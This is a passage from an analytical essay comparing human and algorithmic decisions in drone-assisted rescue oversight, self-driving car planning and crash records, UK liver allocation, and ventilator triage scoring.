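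Automation bias does not explain all of this. The electronic system for telling friends from enemies worked very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and batteries had weak links to other units that could have corrected them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to match. It was right to ask for all of these together, because the crew of the *Vincennes* had plenty of control but fired after misreading correct data.

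### Oversight in a hurry

Earlier experiments disagreed about whether people rely on a machine more when they are short of time, and some even found that they relied on it less. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. The experts did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in front of them. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

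The AI improved the experts' performance overall and offset some of the harm from time pressure. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing bad advice. Under time pressure, the experts moved further towards the AI's figure, which made these errors larger but not more frequent. Even without a time limit, they gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, so an expert who first estimated 30% and then saw the AI's estimate of 60% would typically end up a little below 45%.

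Some of the experts might have changed their minds anyway, since people often answer the same question differently two weeks later. The study is also small, and estimating cells on a screen is much calmer than choosing whom to rescue. But if a larger experiment confirms the result, engineers will have to measure both how often supervisors give in to a machine and how bad the resulting decisions are.

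Automation bias varies in strength. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who had little reason to check the AI's advice on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker among experts doing work that resembled their real jobs, and all four studies that found no bias were of that kind. A dispatcher who knows that lives depend on her may well check more carefully than someone earning a few cents per answer. However, the Patriot crews also had every reason to be careful, and that didn't protect them from automation bias.

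### Arrangements that help

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions, some of them wrong. People corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took a little extra work, and also when they already thought well of AI. So the button for rejecting the drone's recommendation should be as easy to press as the one for accepting it. The dispatcher should also know, before she has to decide, how often the drone is wrong and in which kinds of building.

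Another idea is to make the operator answer before seeing the machine's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that force people to think first, for example by making them decide before the AI shows its decision, reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Participants liked these designs least, so anyone who chooses software by asking users which version they prefer may reject the more effective one.

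The evidence on whether AI explanations help people is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit in 2024. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, but the researchers were exploring many features of the experiments at once and could not tell whether the explanations caused the gain.

The most interesting proposal is to give people and AI different parts of a task. Teams in the 2026 analysis did better when they divided the work this way, though this result was also exploratory. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance, too few to show a clear gain.

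*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions that an AI was unsure about and mostly got wrong. People who saw the AI's leading answers did much better on the questions it had answered correctly, but no better on the others, where they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. People who instead worked on smaller pieces of each question, without seeing the AI's answers, avoided this problem but were hardly more accurate than people with no help.

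For the rescue, this suggests asking the dispatcher a question that she can answer better than the drone can, such as whether the nursery is open or whether the man who reports ten trapped children sounds as if he is lying. The drone can then use her answer in its calculation, and she shouldn't have to guess whether 1.8 is really more than 1.5. She should answer before she sees where the drone would go.

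To keep the operator alert, the rescue service can borrow a method from airport security, where software sometimes adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener spots it. In drills, where no real rescue is at risk, the service could slip in wrong recommendations and count how many she catches. It could also switch off the drone's advice in some drills so that she keeps her skill.

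No arrangement gives the operator more time. Even a six-second check can lead to as many deaths as choosing the better group would prevent. The check is still worth making if she is likely to discover that one of the groups isn't there.

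## Who does better on the road?

A dispatcher who needs six seconds to check a drone's choice couldn't help a self-driving car that will hit someone in one second, so the car has to decide alone. Because self-driving cars and human drivers do the same job over millions of miles, driving also provides the best record for comparing them.

### How a car scores its next move

An automated car makes a new plan many times a second. Each time, it generates many possible paths, called trajectories, for the next few seconds. It predicts what everyone nearby will do, gives each trajectory a penalty score, and starts along the one with the lowest score.

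Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner whose cost formula has explicit moral content. For every trajectory it estimates the risk to each road user, which is the probability of a collision, *p*, multiplied by the harm it would do, *H*. A neural network supplies the probabilities by predicting where the others will go. The harm depends mainly on how much the crash would change a person's speed:

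Δ*v*₁ = *m*₂ ÷ (*m*₁ + *m*₂) × √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² – 2*v*₁*v*₂ cos α)

Here *m* and *v* are the masses and speeds of the two road users, and α is the angle between their paths. If an 1,800-kilogram car runs into a 90-kilogram cyclist, her speed changes twenty times as much as the car's. A second formula turns that change into a number between 0 and 1:

*H* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*c*₀ – *c*₁Δ*v* – *c*₂))

The constants come from American crash records. They differ for people inside and outside vehicles, and *c*₂ also depends on where the impact falls. *H* is the chance of a serious or worse injury. The team chose not to rank death against lifelong disability, but the formula still has a moral effect, because *H* is already close to 1 in a very fast crash. The planner therefore calculates little benefit from slowing from a speed that would kill to one that would maim.

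A car that accepted no risk would never move, so the planner has a maximum acceptable risk instead. It rejects any trajectory above that limit as long as a better one exists. For example, if overtaking some cyclists is too dangerous, the car stays behind them. Among the acceptable trajectories it adds up costs for risk, comfort and lost time, which means that it trades some safety for speed. If no trajectory is acceptable, only risk counts:

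Risk cost = *w*₁*B* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*M* – *w*₁*R*

- *B*, the utilitarian part, is the average risk to everyone involved.
- *E* is the average difference between two road users' risks, so it favours equal treatment.
- *M* is the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It gives priority to the worst-off, an idea that the team takes from Rawls.
- *R* removes part of the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, so that they count for less in the average.

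The weights *w* set how much each principle matters. Suppose the car is committed to passing a cyclist while another car approaches. If it passes close to her, it has a 3% chance of hitting her, with a harm of 0.4. If it swings wide, that chance falls to 0.75%, but there is a 1% chance of a head-on crash, with a harm of 0.5 to both the passenger and the other driver. With equal weights and nobody to blame, the costs in thousandths are:

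| | Pass close | Pass wide |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Inequality | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Worst harm, if γ is 5 | 10.2 | 31.3 |
| **Total, if γ is 5** | **22.2** | **36.9** |
| Worst harm, if γ is 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| **Total, if γ is 10** | **12.1** | **6.6** |

A planner that only minimised total risk would pass close to the cyclist. Adding an equality term would make it leave more room, and adding a worst-harm term as well may make it pass close again, depending on γ. Geisslinger and colleagues introduced γ because the worst-harm term ignores how unlikely the harm is. Its value determines here whether the cyclist's risk is four times as high, yet few drivers could say what it should be. The team leaves the weights and the risk limit to a future social consensus.

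### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner, with all its ethical principles weighted equally, through 2,000 simulated scenarios. Some came from recorded traffic, and the team built others to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considers only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignores risk.

Most risks were close to zero, so the team compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners, which both considered risk, made everyone safer than the standard planner did. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one, and exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less. It moved some risk from them to the car, and their risk fell by more than the car's rose. They still faced more risk than the car because a collision hurts them more.

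The results for simulated crashes were less clear. Total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The team attributes this to the small number of accidents and to errors in the risk model. That explanation is plausible, but the benefit is still better established for predicted risk than for injuries.

All three planners drove through the same simulated traffic, so the comparison isolates the effect of the cost formula, which no comparison between real driverless cars and people does. The simulation also suggests that protecting pedestrians may add little risk for passengers. The people in Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's surveys who didn't want a self-sacrificing car had imagined one that would kill them, and a slight increase in risk should be easier to accept.

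But the simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, whereas a real cyclist might brake or swerve. For the same reason, the team left the responsibility principle out of the tests, so the results don't show whether it would discourage people from stepping in front of cars, as the team hopes. The team also admits that a planner can't easily distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

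### The child in Santa Monica

Taking responsibility into account is especially awkward when a child breaks the rules. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl ran into a street near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and a driverless Waymo taxi hit her. A planner that ignored her age and discounted her risk because she had run into traffic would have given her less protection than it gave a careful adult.

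According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), five cars were queuing at an intersection when a girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 miles per hour. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

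Braking would apparently have endangered no one else, so utilitarians and their opponents would have given the car the same instruction. The outcome depended on how soon it braked and how fast it was already going.

Waymo claimed success on the first point. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), the company said its car hit the child at under 6 miles per hour and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If both brake at 7 metres per second squared, the car started braking about 0.3 seconds earlier than the modelled driver would have.

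The human in this comparison is a computer model. Waymo's researchers have published one called NIEON, which is presumably the source of the 14. It represents a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict, a more demanding standard than the average driver. The model estimates when an unfolding event would surprise this driver enough to make them respond, then applies typical human braking. But peer review of the model is not an independent review of this crash, and Waymo chose the inputs.

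The comparison also assumes that the human would have approached at the Waymo's speed, 17 miles per hour. When a car brakes at a constant rate, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over each metre. The Waymo slowed from 17 to 6 miles per hour before it reached the girl, so the square of its speed fell by 17² – 6² = 253. If it had braked equally hard from the same spot, it would have stopped short of her from any speed below √253, or about 16 miles per hour. Waymo's model human, who slows only to 14, would have stopped in time from any speed below √(17² – 14²), or a little under 10. Both limits would be slightly higher in practice, because a slower car travels less far before the brakes come on. A less alert driver passing the school at 9 miles per hour could therefore have avoided the collision.

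The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened investigation PE26001 on 28 January. NHTSA (2026) noted that the collision happened at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It asked whether the car had been appropriately cautious in those conditions, how Waymo's system is meant to behave near schools (including whether it keeps to posted speed limits), and how it responded after the impact. NHTSA does not appear to have published an outcome by early October 2026.

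A moral calculation could have helped here, well before the girl appeared. A company can work out in advance whether a lower speed is worth the delay, and has time to check the answer. Covering the last 100 metres at 12 miles per hour instead of 17 takes about 5.5 seconds longer. Over a million trips with one passenger each, that adds about 1,500 hours, or $30,000 if an hour is worth $20. If a death counts as $10 million, the lower speed is worthwhile if it prevents at least one death in about 330 million trips. This leaves out the delay to drivers behind, but also any nonfatal injuries the lower speed would prevent.

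### Fifty million miles

It takes more than one collision to show who drives better. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which appears to be the latest peer-reviewed comparison, covers 56.7 million miles without a driver. The largest reduction it found was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's researchers wrote both this paper and an earlier one on 7.1 million miles, which reported 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers had.

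A more independent study, not yet peer-reviewed, comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with 222 billion human miles in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. It excludes motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

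| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| One vehicle only | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |
| Fatal | 0 | 0.02 | too few to tell |

The Waymo column is based on 64 crashes, 14 of which involved known injuries. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where there were only two crashes. The 40% reduction in being hit from behind could be due to chance.

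Waymo supplied the mileage, and companies write the crash reports. Until June 2025 they had to report even trivial scrapes, whereas people fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of 736 crashes from several companies. This is a sensible way to make the crash counts for human drivers and automated cars comparable, but it relies on judgement, and a company may play down its own car's part in a crash.

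Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found evidence of that problem when using a language model to read such reports. In 26 crashes where the location of the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, the model classified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang therefore used the damage data to study rear-end crashes, and still found that other vehicles ran into driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars ran into them.

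Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because they have nobody inside to hurt. Driverless crashes hurt someone less often than human crashes do, and Jang attributes about 42% of that difference to empty cars. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty. Of the 33 crashes with people in the Waymo, 15 caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 6 of the 31 with an empty Waymo. As a rough correction, applying the occupied cars' rate to all 64 crashes gives about 29 such cases instead of 21, or 0.58 per million miles. That is still about two-thirds below the human figure of 1.71, counted the same way.

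Waymo's cars may also have driven on slower and therefore safer roads. Nearly half of their crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published the mileage by speed limit needed to check this.

Deaths are much harder to compare. Human drivers would have about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have a one-in-three chance of having none. A fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash for us to be 95% confident that its rate was lower than the human one. Waymo has since passed that distance, with 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). However, in January 2025 a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles in San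 Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other vehicles. A count of Waymo's fatal crashes includes this one, although the Waymo did nothing to cause it.

### Attention or ethics?

The crashes that Waymo avoids best involve no choice between victims. A person who drives into a tree or the back of a traffic queue has usually looked away, fallen asleep, drunk too much or gone too fast. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes much the same explanation for the machines' advantage, which is that they don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as anyone knows, don't speed. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president also mentions drowsy drivers.

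Waymo's car was stationary in 28 of the company's 64 crashes, and it was not the striking vehicle in 53. Even a perfect moral formula can do little to protect a stationary car from a truck approaching from behind.

Some moral weighing may still contribute to the lower crash rate. When a planner sets how much room to leave a cyclist, it trades her safety against the passenger's time, and a company that values her safety highly should have fewer crashes. Crash totals can't separate this effect from those of better sensors and quicker braking. Researchers would have to change only the formula the planner uses to weigh outcomes, as Geisslinger and colleagues did in simulation.

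The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Teoh and colleagues note that their benchmark includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it reflects how people actually drive rather than how well they could. If a sober, attentive driver crashed half as often as the average one, the comparison would be 1.28 for Waymo against 2.03, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 68% to 37%. Half is only an illustrative figure, and a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful friend would need the real one.

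Better equipment for human drivers might also close some of the gap, though perhaps not much. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a comparison, published by Waymo itself, of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people in the newest cars, which have features such as automatic braking.

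Driverless cars also rely on people for some decisions. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Land Line reports that the car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. Stopping to check was correct, but the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car then passed the bus illegally. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so local drivers may have done no better.

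### When the safe response does harm

The standard response to trouble in many automated cars is to slow down, leave the traffic lane and stop. This is a good rule in most crashes, because another vehicle may hit a car that stops in the road. In October 2023 the rule failed badly for Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company.

A human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, which Teoh and colleagues say probably injured her further. Cruise explained in a recall notice that its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car was programmed to pull over instead of staying put. The company took its cars off the road later that month, and NHTSA afterwards penalised it for failing to report the crash fully.

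An expected-utility calculation could have improved on the rule. Suppose that staying in the lane carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of another serious injury, and that moving with someone underneath is certain to cause one. The car should then stay where it is if the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 1 in 1,000, as it easily could after any collision with a pedestrian. But if the software had treated it as certain that the collision was only a minor side impact, it might have put that chance at zero and moved the car anyway. As in Tempe, the calculation would have had to allow for errors in the sensor reports.

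Most human drivers would have known that a woman had just disappeared in front of the car, and would have got out to look. A Waymo later showed a similar weakness when it killed a cat in San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times reports that the cat had been under the car for several seconds while a woman crouched beside it, trying to coax the cat out. Critics thought a human driver would have noticed something was wrong. Human drivers have failings too, and the one who first hit the woman in the earlier San Francisco crash fled.

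### Germany's rule on victims

Some crashes do leave a car with a choice of victims, and Germany has rules for them. In 2017, a government commission issued twenty guidelines, which ruled out choosing victims by age or other personal features. A 2021 law made some of the guidelines binding. It requires a driverless car to put human life above other interests. If the car can't avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

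The ban limits even ordinary harm reduction. An eighty-year-old is more likely than a twenty-year-old to die from the same impact, so a car that minimised deaths would tend to steer towards the younger person, while one that minimised lost years of life would often steer towards the older. The German rule forbids both, which makes predictions of harm less accurate. Geisslinger and colleagues follow it by leaving age out of their model. They do treat cyclists separately from people in cars, but they base that distinction on physical protection, not personal characteristics.

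The commission was less definite about numbers. It forbade setting one victim off against another, but added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It tried to reconcile the two by arguing that a program is in each person's interest if it lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in which crash. This resembles Harsanyi's argument for impartial choice. The commission also thought that engineers could not standardise real dilemmas between one life and another. The 2021 law contains no rule for comparing one person with three.

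An engineer still has to write a general formula, and it will have consequences in particular cases. Suppose a car must either hit three people who have run into the road or swerve onto the pavement and hit one who is standing there. If each would suffer the same harm, minimising average risk favours hitting the one, and neither equality nor the worst-harm principle protects him. Discounting the risk to the three might, but the team did not test that principle. Under another of the commission's guidelines, those who create the risks of traffic may not sacrifice people who have no part in them. An engineer can follow this guideline by deleting every trajectory that mounts the pavement, and the car will then hit the three.

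## Who does better at choosing which patient to treat?

A car with failed brakes has about a second to choose whom to hit, while a transplant centre has 45 minutes to answer an offer of a liver. The rules for offering livers took years to write. Since 2018 the United Kingdom has used a formula to decide which adult on the waiting list gets the first chance at many of its donated livers. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, had 781 patients on the list in March 2025. The formula estimates how much each of them would gain from a particular liver and picks the patient with the largest estimated gain. It applies to real patients much the same calculation that the Andersons' program Jeremy used.

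### From local doctors to a national score

Until March 2018, a donated liver normally went to the transplant centre for the zone where the donor had died, and doctors there gave it to the patient who seemed to need it most. They had a simple score, based on a few blood tests, for judging need.

Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe how the new method was developed. They used past records to build one model of how long patients survive on the waiting list and another of how long they survive after a transplant. They then used a separate group of patients to simulate giving priority to those with the shortest expected survival without a transplant, the longest with one, or the largest difference between the two. Using the difference gave the best results for deaths on the list and years of life.

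The service calls that difference the Transplant Benefit Score. For a given patient and a given liver,

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver – expected days alive in the same five years without a transplant

The highest possible score is 1,826, the number of days in five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists six facts about the donor that go into the score and 16 about the patient, including age, kidney function and the size of any tumour. Suppose a woman of 62 and a man of 30 are both waiting for a liver.

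| | Woman of 62 | Man of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days alive with the liver | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Expected days alive without it | 300 | 900 |
| Score | 1,300 | 700 |

The woman gets the offer. If her surgeon declines it, the liver goes to the patient with the next highest score.

The score does not decide who gets every liver. Patients who will die very soon without a transplant come first, in order of waiting time. The computer also picks about one liver in ten at random for people with less common reasons for needing a transplant, and ranks these patients by waiting time too. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which made up about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years, still go to a centre whose doctors choose the patient.

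### Fewer deaths on the list

Allen and colleagues report that in the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and patients lived longer after joining it. Survival after a transplant did not get worse.

The longer record is less impressive. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 10% to 11% of adults who joined the list in the three comparison years under the old system had died or become too ill for a transplant within a year. For groups who joined after the change, the figure ranged from 6% to 12%. Some years were clearly better than under the old system and at least one was slightly worse, though the pandemic disrupted transplants in the middle of the period. Survival one year after a transplant did not differ significantly.

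These figures are the closest we have to a comparison between the formula and doctors, but the service replaced local judgement with a score at the same time as it replaced local sharing with national sharing. A very ill patient in a zone with few donors would have gained from national sharing even if doctors had still chosen by need. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, the computer scientists Narayanan, Wang and colleagues accept that the formula saves more lives than the old system did, but suspect that national sharing was part of the reason.

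### The cancer patients

For about the first three years, patients with liver cancer rarely got a liver through the score. Attia and colleagues drew attention to the problem in a letter to the *Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023). Changing only a patient's cancer entry from "no" to "yes" raised the formula's prediction of how long he would live without a transplant, which lowered his score.

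Narayanan and colleagues think this happened because the statisticians fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer. If the cancer patients in the records were healthier in ways the data did not capture, the model fitted to them would make cancer look protective. Each model could seem reasonable by itself, and the fault became obvious only when someone ran the same simulated patients through both.

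Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, clinicians at Leeds and King's College Hospital, defended the scheme in a 2023 letter, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a summary by a reader of Narayanan's essay, they argued that young cancer patients often have fairly stable livers and can do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* similarly found in American data that cancer patients do gain from a transplant, but that patients without cancer are likely to gain more because their livers are failing faster.

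This is a good reason for cancer patients to score lower on average, but it doesn't explain why the formula should predict a longer life for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. The service updated the formula's estimates in October 2022, four and a half years after the launch. In May 2023 it made another correction and stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital.

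### The young patients

The complaint about age is harder to resolve. In 2024 Attia and colleagues calculated scores using the records of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, along with synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317, against 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups were equally ill by standard measures of liver disease. The formula predicted that the older patients would live 263 days without a transplant and the younger ones 861. With a transplant, it predicted 1,599 days for the older patients and 1,573 for the younger ones.

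The two groups differ by about 600 days in predicted survival without a transplant and by 26 days with one. The formula stops counting at five years, and most people who receive a liver survive that long, so nearly everyone's predicted survival after a transplant looks the same. As a result, the score mostly measures need, though it was supposed to measure benefit.

Suppose we remove the limit in the earlier example. If the woman would live one more year without the liver and 12 with it, she gains 11 years. If the man would live four years without it and 35 with it, he gains 31, so he now comes first by a wide margin.

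A patient group had warned of this in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The designers chose five years because they lacked good data for longer periods. In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, who found out by accident that a score would decide her place. She learned how age affected the score by entering figures into a web page built by a surgeon. Her doctors could not overrule the score, and she had nowhere to appeal.

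### Bad predictions and bad targets

The cancer fault was a prediction error, since the formula wrongly estimated what its designers wanted to predict. Perfect forecasts would have fixed it, but not the problem with the five-year limit, which is a choice about what to maximise.

Some of the age gap may also be an error. The formula's estimates of survival without a transplant were based on data from a waiting list on which doctors were already giving livers to the patients they thought most urgent, so no one could see how long those patients would have lived without one. Attia and colleagues suggest that such biases, together with the short follow-up, may make the predicted benefits inaccurate.

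Counting whole lifetimes, as a utilitarian might recommend, would also be a mistake if the service did it one liver at a time. Suppose one liver is available today and another will arrive in a year. If the man gets the first, the woman dies before the second arrives, and the two live about 36 more years in total. If she gets the first and he gets the second, they live about 47. Ranking by lifetime gain would choose the worse plan because, like Winfield's robot, it scores single moves rather than sequences.

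That makes giving priority to urgent patients look quite sensible, and death rates on the list became more equal between age groups under the new scheme. But giving them priority works for the man only if his turn comes. If there is always another urgent patient of 62 ahead of him, he waits until he is too ill for surgery, or spends his thirties in and out of hospital.

The score gives those years no weight, because it counts a day of misery the same as a healthy one. Adjusting for quality of life, as health economists do, would help the man. If a day before the transplant is worth half a healthy day and a day afterwards is worth 0.8, the woman's score falls to 1,130 and the man's rises to 830, which halves the gap between them.

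Choosing what to predict also raises questions of fairness. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* considers predicting how patients will behave, which might help get more benefit from the available livers. Anything that predicts survival could improve a formula meant to maximise it, including the chance that a patient will start drinking again. Some people would welcome the use of that prediction because they think such a patient deserves the liver less, but the formula would use it only to estimate survival, as it would a bad blood test.

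Narayanan and colleagues worry that hospitals adopt utilitarian methods because they are easy to calculate, without the public's agreement. The worry is fair, but the liver scheme is an odd example because it ignores everything that happens after five years, which no utilitarian would choose to do.

### A return to need

The fullest defence of the scheme is a paper by Allen and Taylor, who work for the transplant service, and two clinicians. They base their case on the fall in deaths and promise that the service will investigate signs that some patients are losing out. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the paper mentions the five-year limit but not its effect on the young.

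The service then set up a review. The charity PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. In its *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups asked for a published algorithm, a role for quality of life and another look at the weight given to age. The charity's later statement, *NLOS*, describes the review's draft recommendations, which included a score based on need, an end to using age as an unadjusted factor, a calculator for patients and a way to appeal. The draft also acknowledged that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made.

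Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* in December that the committee had finished and that work to implement its proposals would begin. The allocation policy that took effect two months earlier still used the Transplant Benefit Score, with age among its inputs.

Replacing a benefit score with a need score may change less than it seems to, since the old score already ranked patients mostly by need. Patients being able to see and dispute their scores would be a bigger change.

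### Who gets the ventilator?

In the spring of 2020, hospitals feared that they would run out of ventilators within days. Many American states had plans for this, and most relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. Patients get 0 to 4 points each for the state of their lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys, and a higher score, up to 24, means a higher risk of death. A widely copied plan from the University of Pittsburgh sorted patients into four bands by SOFA score, added points for other illnesses likely to kill them within a few years, and gave ventilators to those with the lowest totals.

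Doctors had designed SOFA to describe how ill a patient was, and it turned out to be a poor way to choose between patients with COVID-19. In 2021 Robert Raschke and colleagues looked back at 675 people who had gone on a ventilator with COVID-19 pneumonia. When a patient who died was compared with one who survived, the one who died had the worse score only 59% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing which of the two had died would be right 50% of the time, and picking the older patient would be right 66% of the time.

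So in a hundred choices between someone a ventilator would save and someone it would not, choosing by SOFA score would pick the right person about 59 times, and favouring the younger person would do so about 66 times. A planner who only wanted to save lives would use age. Most plans avoided using age directly, on grounds of fairness, and so would save about seven fewer lives per hundred such choices. The comparison somewhat understates the accuracy of SOFA, which does better in a mixed group of patients who are not all already on ventilators.

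The score's errors also differed by race. Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues (2021) studied about 113,000 patients in American hospitals and found that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. This is probably partly because SOFA measures kidney failure by creatinine in the blood, which tends to be higher in Black patients, often because of long-standing kidney disease. In the researchers' simulation, the triage rules wrongly excluded about 9% of Black patients from the highest-priority group.

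Disabled people had a similar objection. SOFA assesses brain function with a scale that gives up to five points for speech. Someone who never speaks because of cerebral palsy loses four of them even when she is healthy, which adds two points to her SOFA score and could move her into a worse band. A hospital can correct this error of prediction by comparing her with her usual condition.

Other rules left no room for correction. A 2010 Alabama plan listed people with severe intellectual disability as unlikely candidates for a ventilator, and the state withdrew it in April 2020 after complaints to the federal government. Giving lower priority to people with shorter life expectancies raises a different problem. Even if the forecasts are right, as they may be, the rule would disadvantage disabled and poorer patients, some of whom have fewer years left because of bad housing or bad medical care.

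Doctors using only their own judgment might have done better than the score. Tasnim Sinuff and colleagues (2006) combined 12 studies that compared doctors' forecasts with those of scoring systems during a patient's first day in intensive care. The doctors were clearly better at predicting who would die, although formulas usually do better than experts in such comparisons. They could see the patient and knew things that the scores left out. But a doctor who expects a patient to die may also stop treatment sooner, which makes the forecast come true. The studies also tested predictions rather than choices between patients, and a doctor who predicts well can still choose badly because she is tired or because one patient reminds her of her father.

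### Copying a trusted medic

When several casualties arrive together, experienced medics often disagree about whom to treat first, and nobody can check afterwards who was right. In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the In the Moment programme to build triage systems for such cases. Its researchers measure how trusted people decide, describe those people by a set of attributes, and try to build software that decides as they would, rather than software that finds the correct answer. Part of the plan was to show medical experts the decisions of people and machines without saying which was which, and ask whom they would put in charge.

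Brian Hu and colleagues published one of the programme's first results in 2024. They wrote 62 triage scenarios around six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion, belief in moral desert, and utilitarianism. They told several language models to answer as a person who was high or low in one attribute, and checked whether each model picked the matching option. After an explosion, a medic who believes strongly in moral desert might treat an innocent bystander before the man who caused it, while one with little belief in moral desert would consider only their injuries.

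The models could follow such instructions to some degree. They did better when the researchers asked each question several times, sometimes with the instruction reversed, and counted each answer to a reversed question against the option chosen.

In this design, utilitarianism is one setting among six. That is a modest and quite attractive way to handle disagreement, and it lets a commander know in advance what sort of decisions to expect. But it moves the moral choice to whoever selects the trusted person. A bystander who lives under one medic's profile may die under another's. If all the trusted medics underestimate women's pain, the software will do the same and still get an excellent score, because it is scored on how closely it matches them.

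The scenarios were also short texts with a few options to choose from. Matching a medic on them does not show that more casualties would survive, and the programme can't easily test that because it chose cases where experts disagree about what counts as success.

### AI at the emergency desk

Emergency departments sort patients every day, and here researchers can compare AI with staff. What they compare varies a good deal.

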